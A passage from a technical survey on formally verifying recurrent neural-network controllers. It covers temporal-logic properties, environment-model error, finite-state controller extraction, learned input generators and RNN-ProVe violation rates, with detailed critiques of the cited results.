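It helps on the small network from their introduction, where interval bounds allow values of the running total z up to 3 after three steps, although z is always 0. The bounds show that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x_1 + x_2) with x_1 + x_2. The network then adds −2x_1 to z if x_2 ≥ x_1, and −(x_1 + x_2) otherwise. Neither amount can be positive, which proves z ≤ 2.

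If the environment's equations are piecewise linear, any question about a fixed number of steps becomes a finite set of such problems and is therefore decidable. Questions about an unlimited number of steps are undecidable in general, so a verifier may have to return "unknown".

### Questions without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues write properties in linear temporal logic, which combines inequalities about the environment's state with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". No single method can both prove and disprove "always" and "eventually" claims, so they use three methods.

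| Method | Prove "always" | Disprove "always" | Prove "eventually" | Disprove "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search up to a fixed depth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inductive invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means the method succeeds in some cases. For instance, a finite search can find a moment when the pole falls, but it can't show that the pole never falls.

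An inductive invariant can prove this, and Hosseini and colleagues look for one in two ways. The search for a minimal invariant starts with the initial states and adds the states reached after each step, until a step adds nothing new. On the small network, z starts at 0 and is still 0 after one step, so the search ends immediately and z ≤ 2 always holds. With intervals instead of exact sets, the range of z grows by 1 at every step and the search never ends. The search for a maximal invariant starts with every possible state and repeatedly applies the transition, until all the remaining states satisfy the property. The first few steps from the initial states then need a separate check.

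Hosseini and Lomuscio earlier proposed a simpler test for a region C that the system should never leave. It collects every action the network could take after observing states in C, and checks that none of these actions leads out of C from any state in C. This is sound if the system starts in C, but it again ignores which state led to which action. A network that balances a pole sometimes pushes left and sometimes right, so the test also checks pushes in the wrong direction when the pole is already leaning. It will therefore fail on most balancing tasks, even with a perfect controller.

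The lasso search, which is meant to disprove "eventually" claims, has a more serious problem. It looks for an overlap between the sets of states at two different steps, and it can give a wrong answer even when these sets are exact, as the introduction explained they must be. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1, increases by one at every step, and should eventually reach 10. Its possible values are {0, 1} at the start and {1, 2} after one step. Both sets contain 1, so the printed algorithm reports that the counter may never reach 10, although it always does. The run that starts at 1 and the run that reaches 1 a step later are different runs, and neither returns to 1.

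The fix is to require a single run to have the same environment state and hidden state at both steps. Recursive MILP has variables for every step, so this needs only a few more equations, which the software may already include. A system with continuous values can circle forever without repeating a state exactly, and then a correct search returns "unknown".

### Carts, pendulums and several agents

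Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on simulated control tasks, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds per question. In the cart-pole task, a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The pole starts upright, with the cart in the centre. The property to verify is that the pole never leans by more than a given angle and the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre. As printed, the formula limits the lean in one direction only, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it. They searched up to nine steps deep.

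| Hidden neurons | Limit 4.5° | Limit 6° | Limit 9° | Limit 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Disproved, 2.7 s | Disproved, 2.3 s | Disproved, 2.0 s | Disproved, 2.3 s |
| 32 | Proved, 41.3 s | Timed out | No invariant, 7,571.2 s | Timed out |
| Two layers of 16 | Proved, 9.8 s | Proved, 5.3 s | Proved, 9.3 s | Proved, 11.7 s |

The proof for 32 neurons at 4.5° also covers the three looser limits in that row, because a pole that never leans more than 4.5° never leans more than 18°. The program treated each limit as a separate problem and found no proof for the looser ones, so its running time evidently depends on much more than how strict the limit is.

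Three of the proofs for the two-layer network are also puzzling. They use a maximal invariant found at depth 1, where the printed algorithm checks whether the property holds in every possible state. The property can't hold in every state, because it requires the cart's position to be within 1 and the position ranges from −4.8 to 4.8. The software may have started from a smaller set of states, but the paper doesn't give one.

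In the pendulum task, the network must eventually swing the pendulum to within a given distance of the top. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 questions. With exact sets and a depth of up to 20 steps, checking the closest distance took 183 seconds for a network of 10 neurons and 6,012 seconds for one of 20. For a network with two layers of 10 neurons, checking the loosest distance took 8,626 seconds, and the checks for the other three distances timed out. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the 10-neuron network performed worst. Because the pendulum starts in an uncertain position, any failure found by the lasso search as printed would have to be confirmed by following a single run.

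In the multi-agent task, two or four agents start anywhere in a square and must reach fixed landmarks. One property, "always eventually", requires the first agent to be at a landmark at least once in every window of t steps that begins by step t. The other, "eventually always", requires it to arrive by step t and then stay for t steps. Solving time grew almost exponentially as t increased to 9.

The paper reports that "eventually always" holds and "always eventually" fails, which is impossible. If the agent arrives by step t and stays for t steps, it is at a landmark at step t. Every window in "always eventually" includes step t, so that property must hold too. The labels were probably swapped, since the paper describes the two properties in one order and gives their formulas in the opposite order.

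### Error in the environment model

All these results depend on how well the model matches the environment. Marzari and colleagues state that such proofs require the environment's dynamics to be known or over-approximated.

The pendulum and cart-pole equations contain sines and cosines, which a MILP can't represent exactly. Akintunde and colleagues replace the equations with a trained ReLU network, and Hosseini and colleagues use piecewise-linear approximations. Both papers note that such approximations can be made arbitrarily precise, but neither gives an error bound for its own approximations or adds one to the constraints. As reported, the proofs therefore apply only to the approximate environments, not to the simulators.

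The verifier could account for the error in approximating sin θ by θ, which is less than 0.0002 for angles of up to 0.1 radians. It would replace sin θ with θ + e, where e can take any value between −0.0002 and 0.0002 at each step. As long as the angle stays within 0.1 radians, every run of the real equations is then also a run of the model. This adds one variable per step and loses some precision. Hosseini and colleagues' definitions already allow it, because τ may return a set of next states.

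Without such an enclosure, even a small error can matter. If the actions stay the same, an error in the pendulum's state near the upright position can grow by about 21% per step, or nearly 50-fold over 20 steps. The network may correct the error, or it may switch to a different push and make the error worse.

The cart-pole results suggest that the difference is not always small. Hosseini and colleagues report that the 16-neuron network breaks the 18° limit within the nine steps they searched. With the simulator's standard settings, a pole that starts upright and at rest leans only about 12° after nine pushes in the same direction, and the cart moves about 0.14 units, far less than the permitted 1. The network can't have broken either limit in that time. Perhaps the verification allowed unstated starting speeds or used longer time steps. Otherwise, the approximate cart-pole behaves quite differently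 from the real one, and the reported violation is spurious.

An engineer can test a counterexample by running it in the simulator, but can't test a proof that way. To extend a proof based on an invariant to the real system, the engineer only needs to bound the model's error over a single step. If the model always moves to a state at least δ inside the edge of the invariant, and the real equations differ from the model by less than δ per step, then the real system also stays inside, however long it runs. A minimal invariant usually has no such margin, because it contains only states that the model reaches, so the engineer would have to look for a slightly larger one.

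The model's range also needs checking. If a piecewise-linear approximation covers only angles up to 24° and the constraints require every state to be in that range, the MILP excludes any run in which the pole falls further. The verifier would then miss these failures and could return a vacuous proof. Adding an "out of range" state and treating it as a violation avoids this.

Even a perfect enclosure of the simulator's equations leaves out friction, delays and worn parts that the simulator ignores. Recordings from the real machine can test for these effects. Each recorded step gives a state, an action and the next state, which τ should allow. As with the automaton C, the share of recorded steps that the model rejects estimates how often it is wrong.

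### Which starting states lead to failure

A verifier can also work backward from a failure to the states that cause it. Zhang and Xu work in both directions for a closed loop whose controller and environment are both recurrent ReLU networks. For each step t, they compute the set of all pairs (s_1, s_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to, and represent it as a hybrid zonotope. Keeping only the pairs with s_1 in the starting set gives the forward reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at step t. Keeping only the pairs with s_t in an unsafe region gives the backward reachable set, which contains every starting state that leads there.

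An engineer can use the backward set to identify which starting conditions to rule out, whereas a single counterexample gives only one of them. The backward set takes more computation because the pairs have to cover every starting state of interest. Zhang and Xu therefore recommend the forward set for proving safety and the backward set for explaining failures.

Each ReLU whose sign is uncertain adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three equations. To limit the number of binary factors, Zhang and Xu replace some of these ReLUs with triangles that enclose both pieces of the function, starting with the smallest triangles by area. Their main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers, sampled every 0.1 seconds. One network with 4 hidden neurons imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates the controller. The number of uncertain ReLUs is 3 at step 2, 5 at step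 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. The sets were exact with nine binary factors and visibly larger with two.

"Exact" here means exact for the trained networks. The carts obey linear equations, so a MILP or a hybrid zonotope could represent their motion between samples without a neural network. Training a network to imitate them introduced an error, and Zhang and Xu give no bound on it. As they define it, the network for the carts takes only the controller's forces as input, and its hidden state starts at zero wherever the carts are. It would therefore predict the same motion from any two starting positions that lead the controller to apply the same forces, even if the real carts would move differently.

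The cart example also includes infeasible sequences. Zhang and Xu define the unsafe sequences as those in which each state follows from the one before. But they construct them by taking every combination of an unsafe starting state and one state from the reachable set at each later step, so some sequences jump from one run to another.

### Extracting a finite controller

If the environment has finitely many states, verification doesn't need piecewise-linear approximations. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) studies networks that act in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and different states may produce the same observation. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes verifying a recurrent network in a POMDP as hard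 in general, but notes that efficient methods exist for a finite-state controller.

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and the latest observation determine the probability of each action and, together with the action taken, determine the next node. In one of Carr and colleagues' examples, three states produce the same observation, and the controller must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. With one memory node, a controller that always moves up succeeds with a probability of only 1/3. With two nodes, it can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

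To extract such a controller from a recurrent network, they insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most 3^B memory nodes. They then run the modified network in the POMDP many times and record which node follows which. Unlike L*, which chooses its own test strings, this method learns only from sequences that the environment produces.

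Combining the controller with the POMDP gives a Markov chain, a system in which fixed probabilities determine every move between states. Each state is a pair of an environment state and a memory node. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool can build such a model by starting from the initial state and adding successors until no new ones appear. The model then contains only reachable pairs, so nobody has to write a separate input set. For a children's board game about picking fruit, the resulting model has around 22,500 states.

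The model checker assigns each state an unknown p, the probability of reaching the goal from that state. For a goal state p is 1, for a state that can't reach the goal it is 0, and for every other state it is the average of its successors' p, weighted by the transition probabilities. Solving these linear equations gives the probability of reaching the goal with no limit on the number of steps.

If the controller fails, Carr and colleagues look at the states responsible. If its choices in those states are close to random, they train the network further on examples that start from them. If its choices are definite but wrong, they allow more memory nodes and extract a new controller. An earlier version of the method, in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), relied on a memory structure that people designed for each task.

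In the largest test, the environment had 160,000 states and the controller had to reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The extracted controller had nine memory nodes and succeeded with a probability of 0.98. The whole process took 8,173 seconds, while PRISM-POMDP, a tool that computes policies without a neural network, ran out of memory. The traditional tools were much faster on small mazes, taking 0.3 seconds in one case where this process took 80. On a maze with 23 states, the controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10% higher than the best tool's 12.04, so Carr and colleagues' statement that their results are within 2% of the optimum doesn't hold for every task.

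The guarantee covers the extracted controller, not the original network. That is enough if engineers install the controller, but if they install the network, the guarantee may not hold, because the two can act differently wherever the compressed hidden state loses a distinction that the network uses. Carr and colleagues don't report how often the two choose the same action.

The guarantee also assumes that the POMDP's probabilities are correct. If, at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.001, the probability of success over 40 steps can be wrong by up to 0.04. A result of 0.98 would then guarantee only 0.94. Storm, the model checker that Volk and colleagues describe, can also analyse decision processes in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. Continuous environments remain difficult because an engineer first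 has to divide their states into finitely many groups. That step, which the 2019 paper leaves to future work, raises the same question of whether the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do.

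## Inputs produced by a learned generator

An engineer can write equations for how a cart moves, but no short set of constraints separates images of runways from all other images. A neural network can instead learn to imitate camera recordings of runways.

Such a network is a generator g. It takes a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, and outputs an input or a whole input sequence that resembles the recorded ones. The engineer chooses a region Z of latent vectors, usually a box, and the input set is everything the generator produces from it:

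S = {g(z) | z ∈ Z}.

The verifier feeds the output of the generator g into the network f and proves that the property holds for f(g(z)) for every z in the generator's input set Z. Verifying the combined network is an ordinary verification problem with z as the input. The proof covers only the sequences that g can produce from Z.

Suppose the plant from the introduction usually empties its 4-unit tank in two hours, drawing between 1 and 2 units in the first hour. A generator trained on its records might learn g(z) = (z, 4 − z) for z in [1, 2]. On the toy network, h_2 = z + (4 − z) = 4 for every z, which proves h_2 ≤ 4.5. The verifier gets this result only if it expresses its bounds in terms of z. If it first reduces the generator's outputs to the ranges [1, 2] and [2, 3], the bound is 5 again.

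Real records will differ slightly from the generator's outputs, for instance because the meters are inaccurate. If each reading may be off by up to r, then x_1 = z + e_1 and x_2 = 4 − z + e_2, so h_2 = 4 + e_1 + e_2 can reach 4 + 2r. The verifier can prove h_2 ≤ 4.5 only if r is at most 0.25. Without this allowance (r = 0), the input set is a line segment in the plane of possible pairs, so a proof would cover almost no real records.

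### Steering an aircraft by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to verify a feedforward network used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network reads a single greyscale picture of 8 × 16 pixels from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

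Their generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers, and outputs a picture. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from training pictures while the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network misclassifies. The training data were 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The latent numbers account for variation that p and θ don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

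Most verifiers could handle only plain ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce the original generator's images. They also narrowed the range of both latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], removing 36% of the latent space, because latent vectors near the edge often produced images with artefacts.

They then divided the aircraft's possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent vector in the region can produce. The aircraft's equations of motion, which Katz and colleagues wrote by hand, gave the cells it could reach in one time step. The rest was a search over cells:

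- A cell is safe if no chain of possible moves leads from it off the runway. The search proved this for every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outward.
- From any position within 10 metres of the centre line and any heading error up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank toward the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. It is then an inductive invariant, so the aircraft stays there.

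The second result has no time limit, but the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and would leave the 200-metre stretch of runway in the training data after 40 seconds. After that, the proof assumes that the rest of the runway looks like that stretch.

The analysis also allows any latent vector at every time step, so the dashes of the centre line may jump between pictures. For a feedforward network, this only makes the result somewhat pessimistic. A recurrent network could react to the jumps, and a verifier could then report failures that would not occur on a real runway.

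### Choosing the latent region

Two other designs, also tested on feedforward networks, show how important the choice of Z is. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues wanted the input set to contain every realistic image. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses images into latent vectors and a second reconstructs the images from those vectors. Training makes the latent vectors roughly follow a standard normal distribution. The verifier uses only the second network, and Z is the cube in which every latent number lies between −c and c.

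Toledo and colleagues write that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent dimension. The share falls as dimensions are added. With c = 3, the cube contains 99.5% of latent vectors in two dimensions but only 25% in 512, the dimension of their generators for drone images. These percentages also measure coverage of the generator's output, not of real images.

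The first test used a small classifier of clothing pictures and 20 properties, such as "if the picture is classified as a sneaker, then sandal must score higher than shirt". Most counterexamples found without the generator looked like noise, while many found with it looked like shoes or trousers. With the generator, the verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs in 100 runs, five for each property. No verifier proved any property without the generator, although nnenum crashed on many of those problems.

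To measure realism, Toledo and colleagues computed how well a larger autoencoder reproduced each counterexample. Using the generator raised the median similarity from below 0.1 to above 0.6. But counterexamples found with the generator often scored higher than real test images, so high scores may partly reflect smoothness, which makes images easy for any autoencoder to reproduce.

The verifiers could not handle a larger network that steers a drone, so the experiment tested that network only with an attack. The attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE and two with a GAN. The violations it missed when using a generator were not necessarily infeasible. Both generators learned from the same images, so the difference between six and two must come from the generators or from luck in the search.

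Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start from a given image x and learn how changes such as fog or a slanted camera alter it. Two extra networks, μ and σ, compute the mean and standard deviation of the latent vectors that belong to x, and the input set is

{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

The property holds if the classifier labels all these images correctly. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images could be certified within 20 minutes each.

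| Images and type of change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The values of δ are small. A standard normal number falls within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time, and within 0.5 about 38% of the time. A proof for δ = 0.1 therefore covers at most about 8% of the changes that the generator would produce at random, and less if z has several coordinates. The 76 digits certified for shear are proven safe only for the small range of shear that δ allows.

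A person has to look at each counterexample to tell whether the classifier is at fault or the image was badly generated. For badly generated images, Wu and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for the generator. The shear problem has since become a standard test, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it among the contest's benchmarks.

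### Measuring what the generator leaves out

To find out how well a generator covers the feasible sequences, an engineer can take recordings that played no part in its training and measure how far each one is from the nearest output. For a recorded sequence x, the distance that matches the allowance r is

d(x) = the minimum over z in Z of the largest |x_t − g_t(z)| over all steps t.

The generator output nearest to the tank record (1.6, 2.8) is (1.4, 2.6), produced by z = 1.4, so the distance is 0.2. For a larger generator, gradient descent can search for a z whose output is close to the record. The search may miss the nearest output and overstate the distance, which is a conservative error.

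Katz and colleagues used the verifier itself to compute such distances, measured as straight-line distance between pictures. This revealed a bad generator that had learned to draw only pictures from between the dashes of the centre line. But they measured distances to the training pictures, which a generator can match better than new ones, and they did not include the distances in the proof. Their generator has four inputs, so its pictures form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Almost every real picture lies off that surface, so strictly the proof does not cover it. They list combining the generator with pixel noise as future work.

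Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that would fill this gap. If a generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability every real changed image is within a distance β of an output whose latent vector has length at most α. Here β corresponds to r, and α determines how large δ must be. The specification that Wu and colleagues verify does not allow for β, and they warn that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice.

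Another option is a flow, a generator that also runs in reverse, so every input has its own latent vector. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow to describe the inputs for verification. The specification then no longer needs the distance, only a choice of how much of the latent space to cover. The drawback is that the latent vector is as long as the input.

#### Turning distances into a probability

Conformal prediction uses the distances between held-out recordings and the generator's outputs to give a statistical guarantee about new sequences. Given n held-out recordings and an acceptable probability α of missing the next sequence, it sets r to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest distance. The next sequence is then within r of some output with probability at least 1 − α, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recordings.

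With 99 held-out tank records and α = 5%, r is the 95th smallest distance. If that is 0.2, then h_2 is at most 4.4 on everything within r of the generator's outputs, and the next record satisfies h_2 ≤ 4.5 with probability at least 95%. For α = 1%, r is the largest of the 99 distances. If one unusual day had a distance of 0.6, the bound on h_2 rises to 5.2 and the proof fails.

Running the network on the same 99 records gives a similar figure without a generator or verifier. If the records are interchangeable, the chance that all 99 pass and the next one fails is at most 1%. The proof also establishes a region in which the network cannot fail. If some patterns become more common at the plant, the test result may no longer apply, but the proof still holds for every sequence within r of the generator's outputs.

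Rare events are the most likely to fall outside that region. If an event occurs once in 10,000 sequences, omitting it barely raises a generator's average training loss. Even if the generator learns the event, the event's latent vector may lie far from the centre, outside a small Z. The held-out recordings probably won't reveal the gap either, since 999 of them contain no such event about 90% of the time. An engineer who knows of a rare event, such as an emergency shutdown, can deliberately record or simulate it and check its distance separately.

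### Errors in learned dynamics

A generator can also produce a sequence one step at a time. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, replacing the hand-written function τ in the closed loop. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate.

Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most e, and the closed loop increases any difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After T steps, the predicted state is wrong by at most

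e(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(T−1)).

With e = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound on accumulated error is 0.2 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2. For L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, regardless of T. With a recurrent controller, L must also account for the hidden state, because a wrong input at one step affects later actions too. The bound e comes from recorded states and is not guaranteed once the model drifts to unrecorded ones.

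*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each predicted state, then checks that every state in the intervals is safe. If each step's interval were calibrated separately, a 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require each interval to hold with probability 99.75%. That takes at least 399 held-out runs and gives very wide intervals. The paper instead uses a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that gives each run a single score, its largest prediction error after weighting the errors by time step. The weights allow wider intervals at steps where errors are usually larger, and 19 held-out runs are enough for a 95% guarantee.

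The guarantee depends on the runs coming from the controller being verified, since a different controller visits different states. Ma and colleagues train the controller together with the dynamics model, so they would need new runs after the controller's last change. Their controllers choose each action from the current state alone.

### The cost of verifying two networks together

A generator makes verification easier because the verifier can divide a space of two state variables into cells, which it can't do with a space of 128 pixels. But the verifier must also propagate bounds through the generator, which is often larger than the network being verified. The generator in the aircraft example has 1,024 hidden neurons, far more than the network that takes its images as input.

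The computation required has influenced how generators are designed. Toledo and colleagues limited theirs to 24 hidden neurons for the clothing pictures and replaced its final sigmoid with a function made of three straight segments, so that every verifier could run it. Wu and colleagues kept the sigmoid and bounded it with straight lines, adding tighter ones wherever the solver found a spurious counterexample. For their smallest pair of digit networks, this raised the largest δ they could prove from 0.139 to 0.157 on average, and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

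In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) joined the generator, the controller and the equations of motion over several time steps and bounded them together, which kept links between steps that separate bounds would lose. They also introduced a braking task, in which a car must stop before reaching an obstacle that its camera sees. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combined this approach with several others. They also searched backward from a collision to the states that could lead to it. Each row of the table covers 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds.

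| Generator | Verifier | GPU-hours | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | 2024 method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | 2026 method | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | 2026 method | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Of the 1,043 hours, about 1,030 went to cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. The colour run is unfinished, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that completing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The run also uses a simpler network to read the images than the original benchmark. In a test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the full-size original, although the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

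The world model in the last row is a generator whose latent numbers stand for physical conditions, such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. It has 29,000 parameters and reproduced held-out images better than a GAN with 3.86 million, scoring 0.82 to the GAN's 0.49 on a similarity measure where identical images score 1. These scores are averages over simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee links the model to the camera. Their training runs hold the conditions fixed throughout each run, but the proof lets them change at every step, so it also covers runs in which the lighting changes between images, at 20 images per second.

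Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a generator with no latent numbers, which produces exactly one image for each state. In four benchmarks, the sets of reachable states were between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN, and the images were more accurate. Part of this gain must come from leaving out variation, because a real camera gives different images of the same state as the light changes. Geng and colleagues say that their proofs hold only for the loop with the generator in it, and that large changes in lighting may be difficult for their model.

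### Recurrent networks and sequence generators

No published work appears to verify a recurrent network over the outputs of a learned sequence generator. In May 2026, Marzari and Marchesini described existing verifiers for recurrent networks as assuming a bounded error at each step. The closest case is Zhang and Xu's pair of carts, in which a recurrent network trained to imitate the carts supplies the controller's inputs.

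If a ReLU generator turns one latent vector z into a whole sequence, as in the tank example, an engineer can unroll the recurrent network and place the generator in front of it to form a feedforward network that existing verifiers accept. Because every step depends on the same z, a condition such as the lighting stays fixed throughout the sequence, and a verifier that bounds the output in terms of z can use this constraint.

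The size of the verification problem is the more likely obstacle. A generator like the one for the runway, producing one picture per step for 20 steps, could require 20,480 binary variables, on top of the 640 for the introduction's layer of 32 recurrent neurons. The approximate methods avoid binary variables, but Lin and Hong found that the bounds these methods compute loosen over long sequences even when the inputs are simple boxes. A first test would therefore probably need short sequences of a few sensor readings, which a small generator can produce.

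## A learned classifier of feasible hidden states

A verifier that can identify feasible hidden states can test a recurrent network on them without describing the inputs that produced them. Marzari and Marchesini take this approach with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Their method, RNN-ProVe, learns from recordings which hidden states are feasible, and needs neither equations for the environment nor a generator.

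In their main task, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It sees only the cells next to it, and obstacles fill about a fifth of the grid. Suppose the agent is in a cell with an obstacle on its right. It could have arrived by any of several routes, and each leaves a different hidden state, so the agent might avoid the obstacle after one route and walk into it after another.

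RNN-ProVe fixes the environment's state s (here, the agent's cell) and the observation o that the agent receives there. The goal is to find the violation rate, which is the share of feasible hidden states h that make the agent choose an undesired action, such as moving right. An extra output layer turns the agent's choice into a single number f(h, o), which is zero or negative exactly when the agent chooses the undesired action.

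### From recordings to a violation rate

The method has five steps:

1. While the agent trains, a program records pairs (s, h) of an environment state and the agent's hidden state on reaching it. The simulator supplies s, which the agent itself can't see. During training the agent also tries actions it doesn't currently prefer, so it reaches the same cell by many routes.
2. A small feed-forward network, the classifier, learns to output 1 if h is feasible in state s and 0 if it isn't. It serves as an approximate feasibility oracle.
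3. For the state under test, the program draws random vectors from a box that contains every possible hidden state. For a GRU that starts at zero, each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so this box is easy to write down.
4. The classifier discards the vectors it considers infeasible in that state.
5. The program runs the agent on each remaining vector together with o. The estimated violation rate is the number of undesired actions divided by the number of remaining vectors.

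For example, if the classifier accepts 120 of 1,000 vectors and the agent would hit the obstacle on 6 of those, the estimated rate is 5%.

### Why the exact rate is hard to compute

Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing the exact answer is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. For example, three of the four possible assignments satisfy "a or b". Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and nobody knows a fast method for formulas with many variables.

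The proof starts from a construction by Guy Katz and colleagues, which turns a formula into a feed-forward network that violates a property exactly on the inputs that represent satisfying assignments. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) showed that this construction matches satisfying assignments to violations one to one, so counting a network's violations is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. If a recurrent network runs for one step with a fixed observation, the hidden state is its only input, and it is an ordinary feed-forward network. A method that could always compute the violation rate of recurrent networks could therefore count the satisfying assignments of formulas.

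The 2023 paper counts points on a finite grid of inputs, but RNN-ProVe's definition uses volume, and a single point has no volume. The argument still works if each assignment corresponds to a small cube instead. For instance, the network could treat a coordinate as true above 1/2 and false below it. With n variables, each assignment then fills a cube of volume 1/2^n, apart from a thin layer between the cubes, and the total volume gives the count.

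The proof uses the special case in which every vector in the box is feasible, so the problem would remain hard even with a perfect feasibility oracle. Marzari and colleagues make the same point in their survey. The problem is also hard in practice. The exact counting algorithm in the 2023 paper keeps halving the input box until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It took more than three hours for small networks with two inputs, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

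But an estimate is much easier than an exact count, because by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of random samples needed doesn't depend on the number of hidden neurons.

### The violation rates

Marzari and Marchesini trained ten agents for each task, all with GRUs. In the grid task, the undesired action is any that leads to a collision. In the second task, two agents must push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The undesired behavior is failing to push when in front of the box. The table gives the average rates from one million random vectors, with and without the classifier, and the errors are for 99% confidence.

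| Task | Hidden neurons | Rate without classifier (%) | Rate with classifier (%) | Stated error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 23.87 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | 21.24 | 13.37 | 1.05 |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | 4.94 | 0.79 | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | Not reported | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | Not reported | 1.73 | 2.12 |

On the 4×4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also build an exact feasibility oracle. Combined with a slower verifier, it gave a rate of 1.44%, almost the same as the 1.42% from the learned classifier. Most of the 23.87% found without a classifier therefore came from spurious counterexamples. The classifier rejected 87% of the random vectors, and about 27% of the rejected vectors led to a collision.

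The agents on the 8×8 grid earned high rewards in training, but they choose a colliding action on 13% of the accepted hidden states. A map of this rate by cell shows that it is highest in certain places near obstacles. An engineer could use the map to decide where an agent needs more training.

For the 16×16 grid and both box-pushing tasks, the stated error is larger than the rate. Taken at face value, the result for the 16×16 grid puts the rate between 0 and 3.4%, so it doesn't establish that the rate is below 1%.

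For box pushing, Marzari and Marchesini count a violation for the team if at least one agent fails, but report only the rate of the worse agent. If two agents each fail in 1.73% of cases, the team could fail in up to 3.46%, because the agents may fail in different cases. The team's actual rate depends on which hidden states the two agents have at the same time, and testing each agent separately can't determine that. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

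### What the theorem bounds

The stated errors come from Theorem 2 of the paper. Let H be the box of hidden states and Γ the set of feasible hidden states on which the agent fails. Let p̂ be the share of failures among N accepted vectors, and ê the classifier's error rate on M held-out examples. The theorem claims that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − Vol(Γ)/Vol(H)| ≤ ê + ε_clf + ε_ver,

provided that

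N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver) / (2ε_ver²) and M ≥ ln(2/δ_clf) / (2ε_clf²).

The terms ε_ver and ε_clf allow for sampling error in the failure rate and in the classifier's error rate, and δ = δ_ver + δ_clf.

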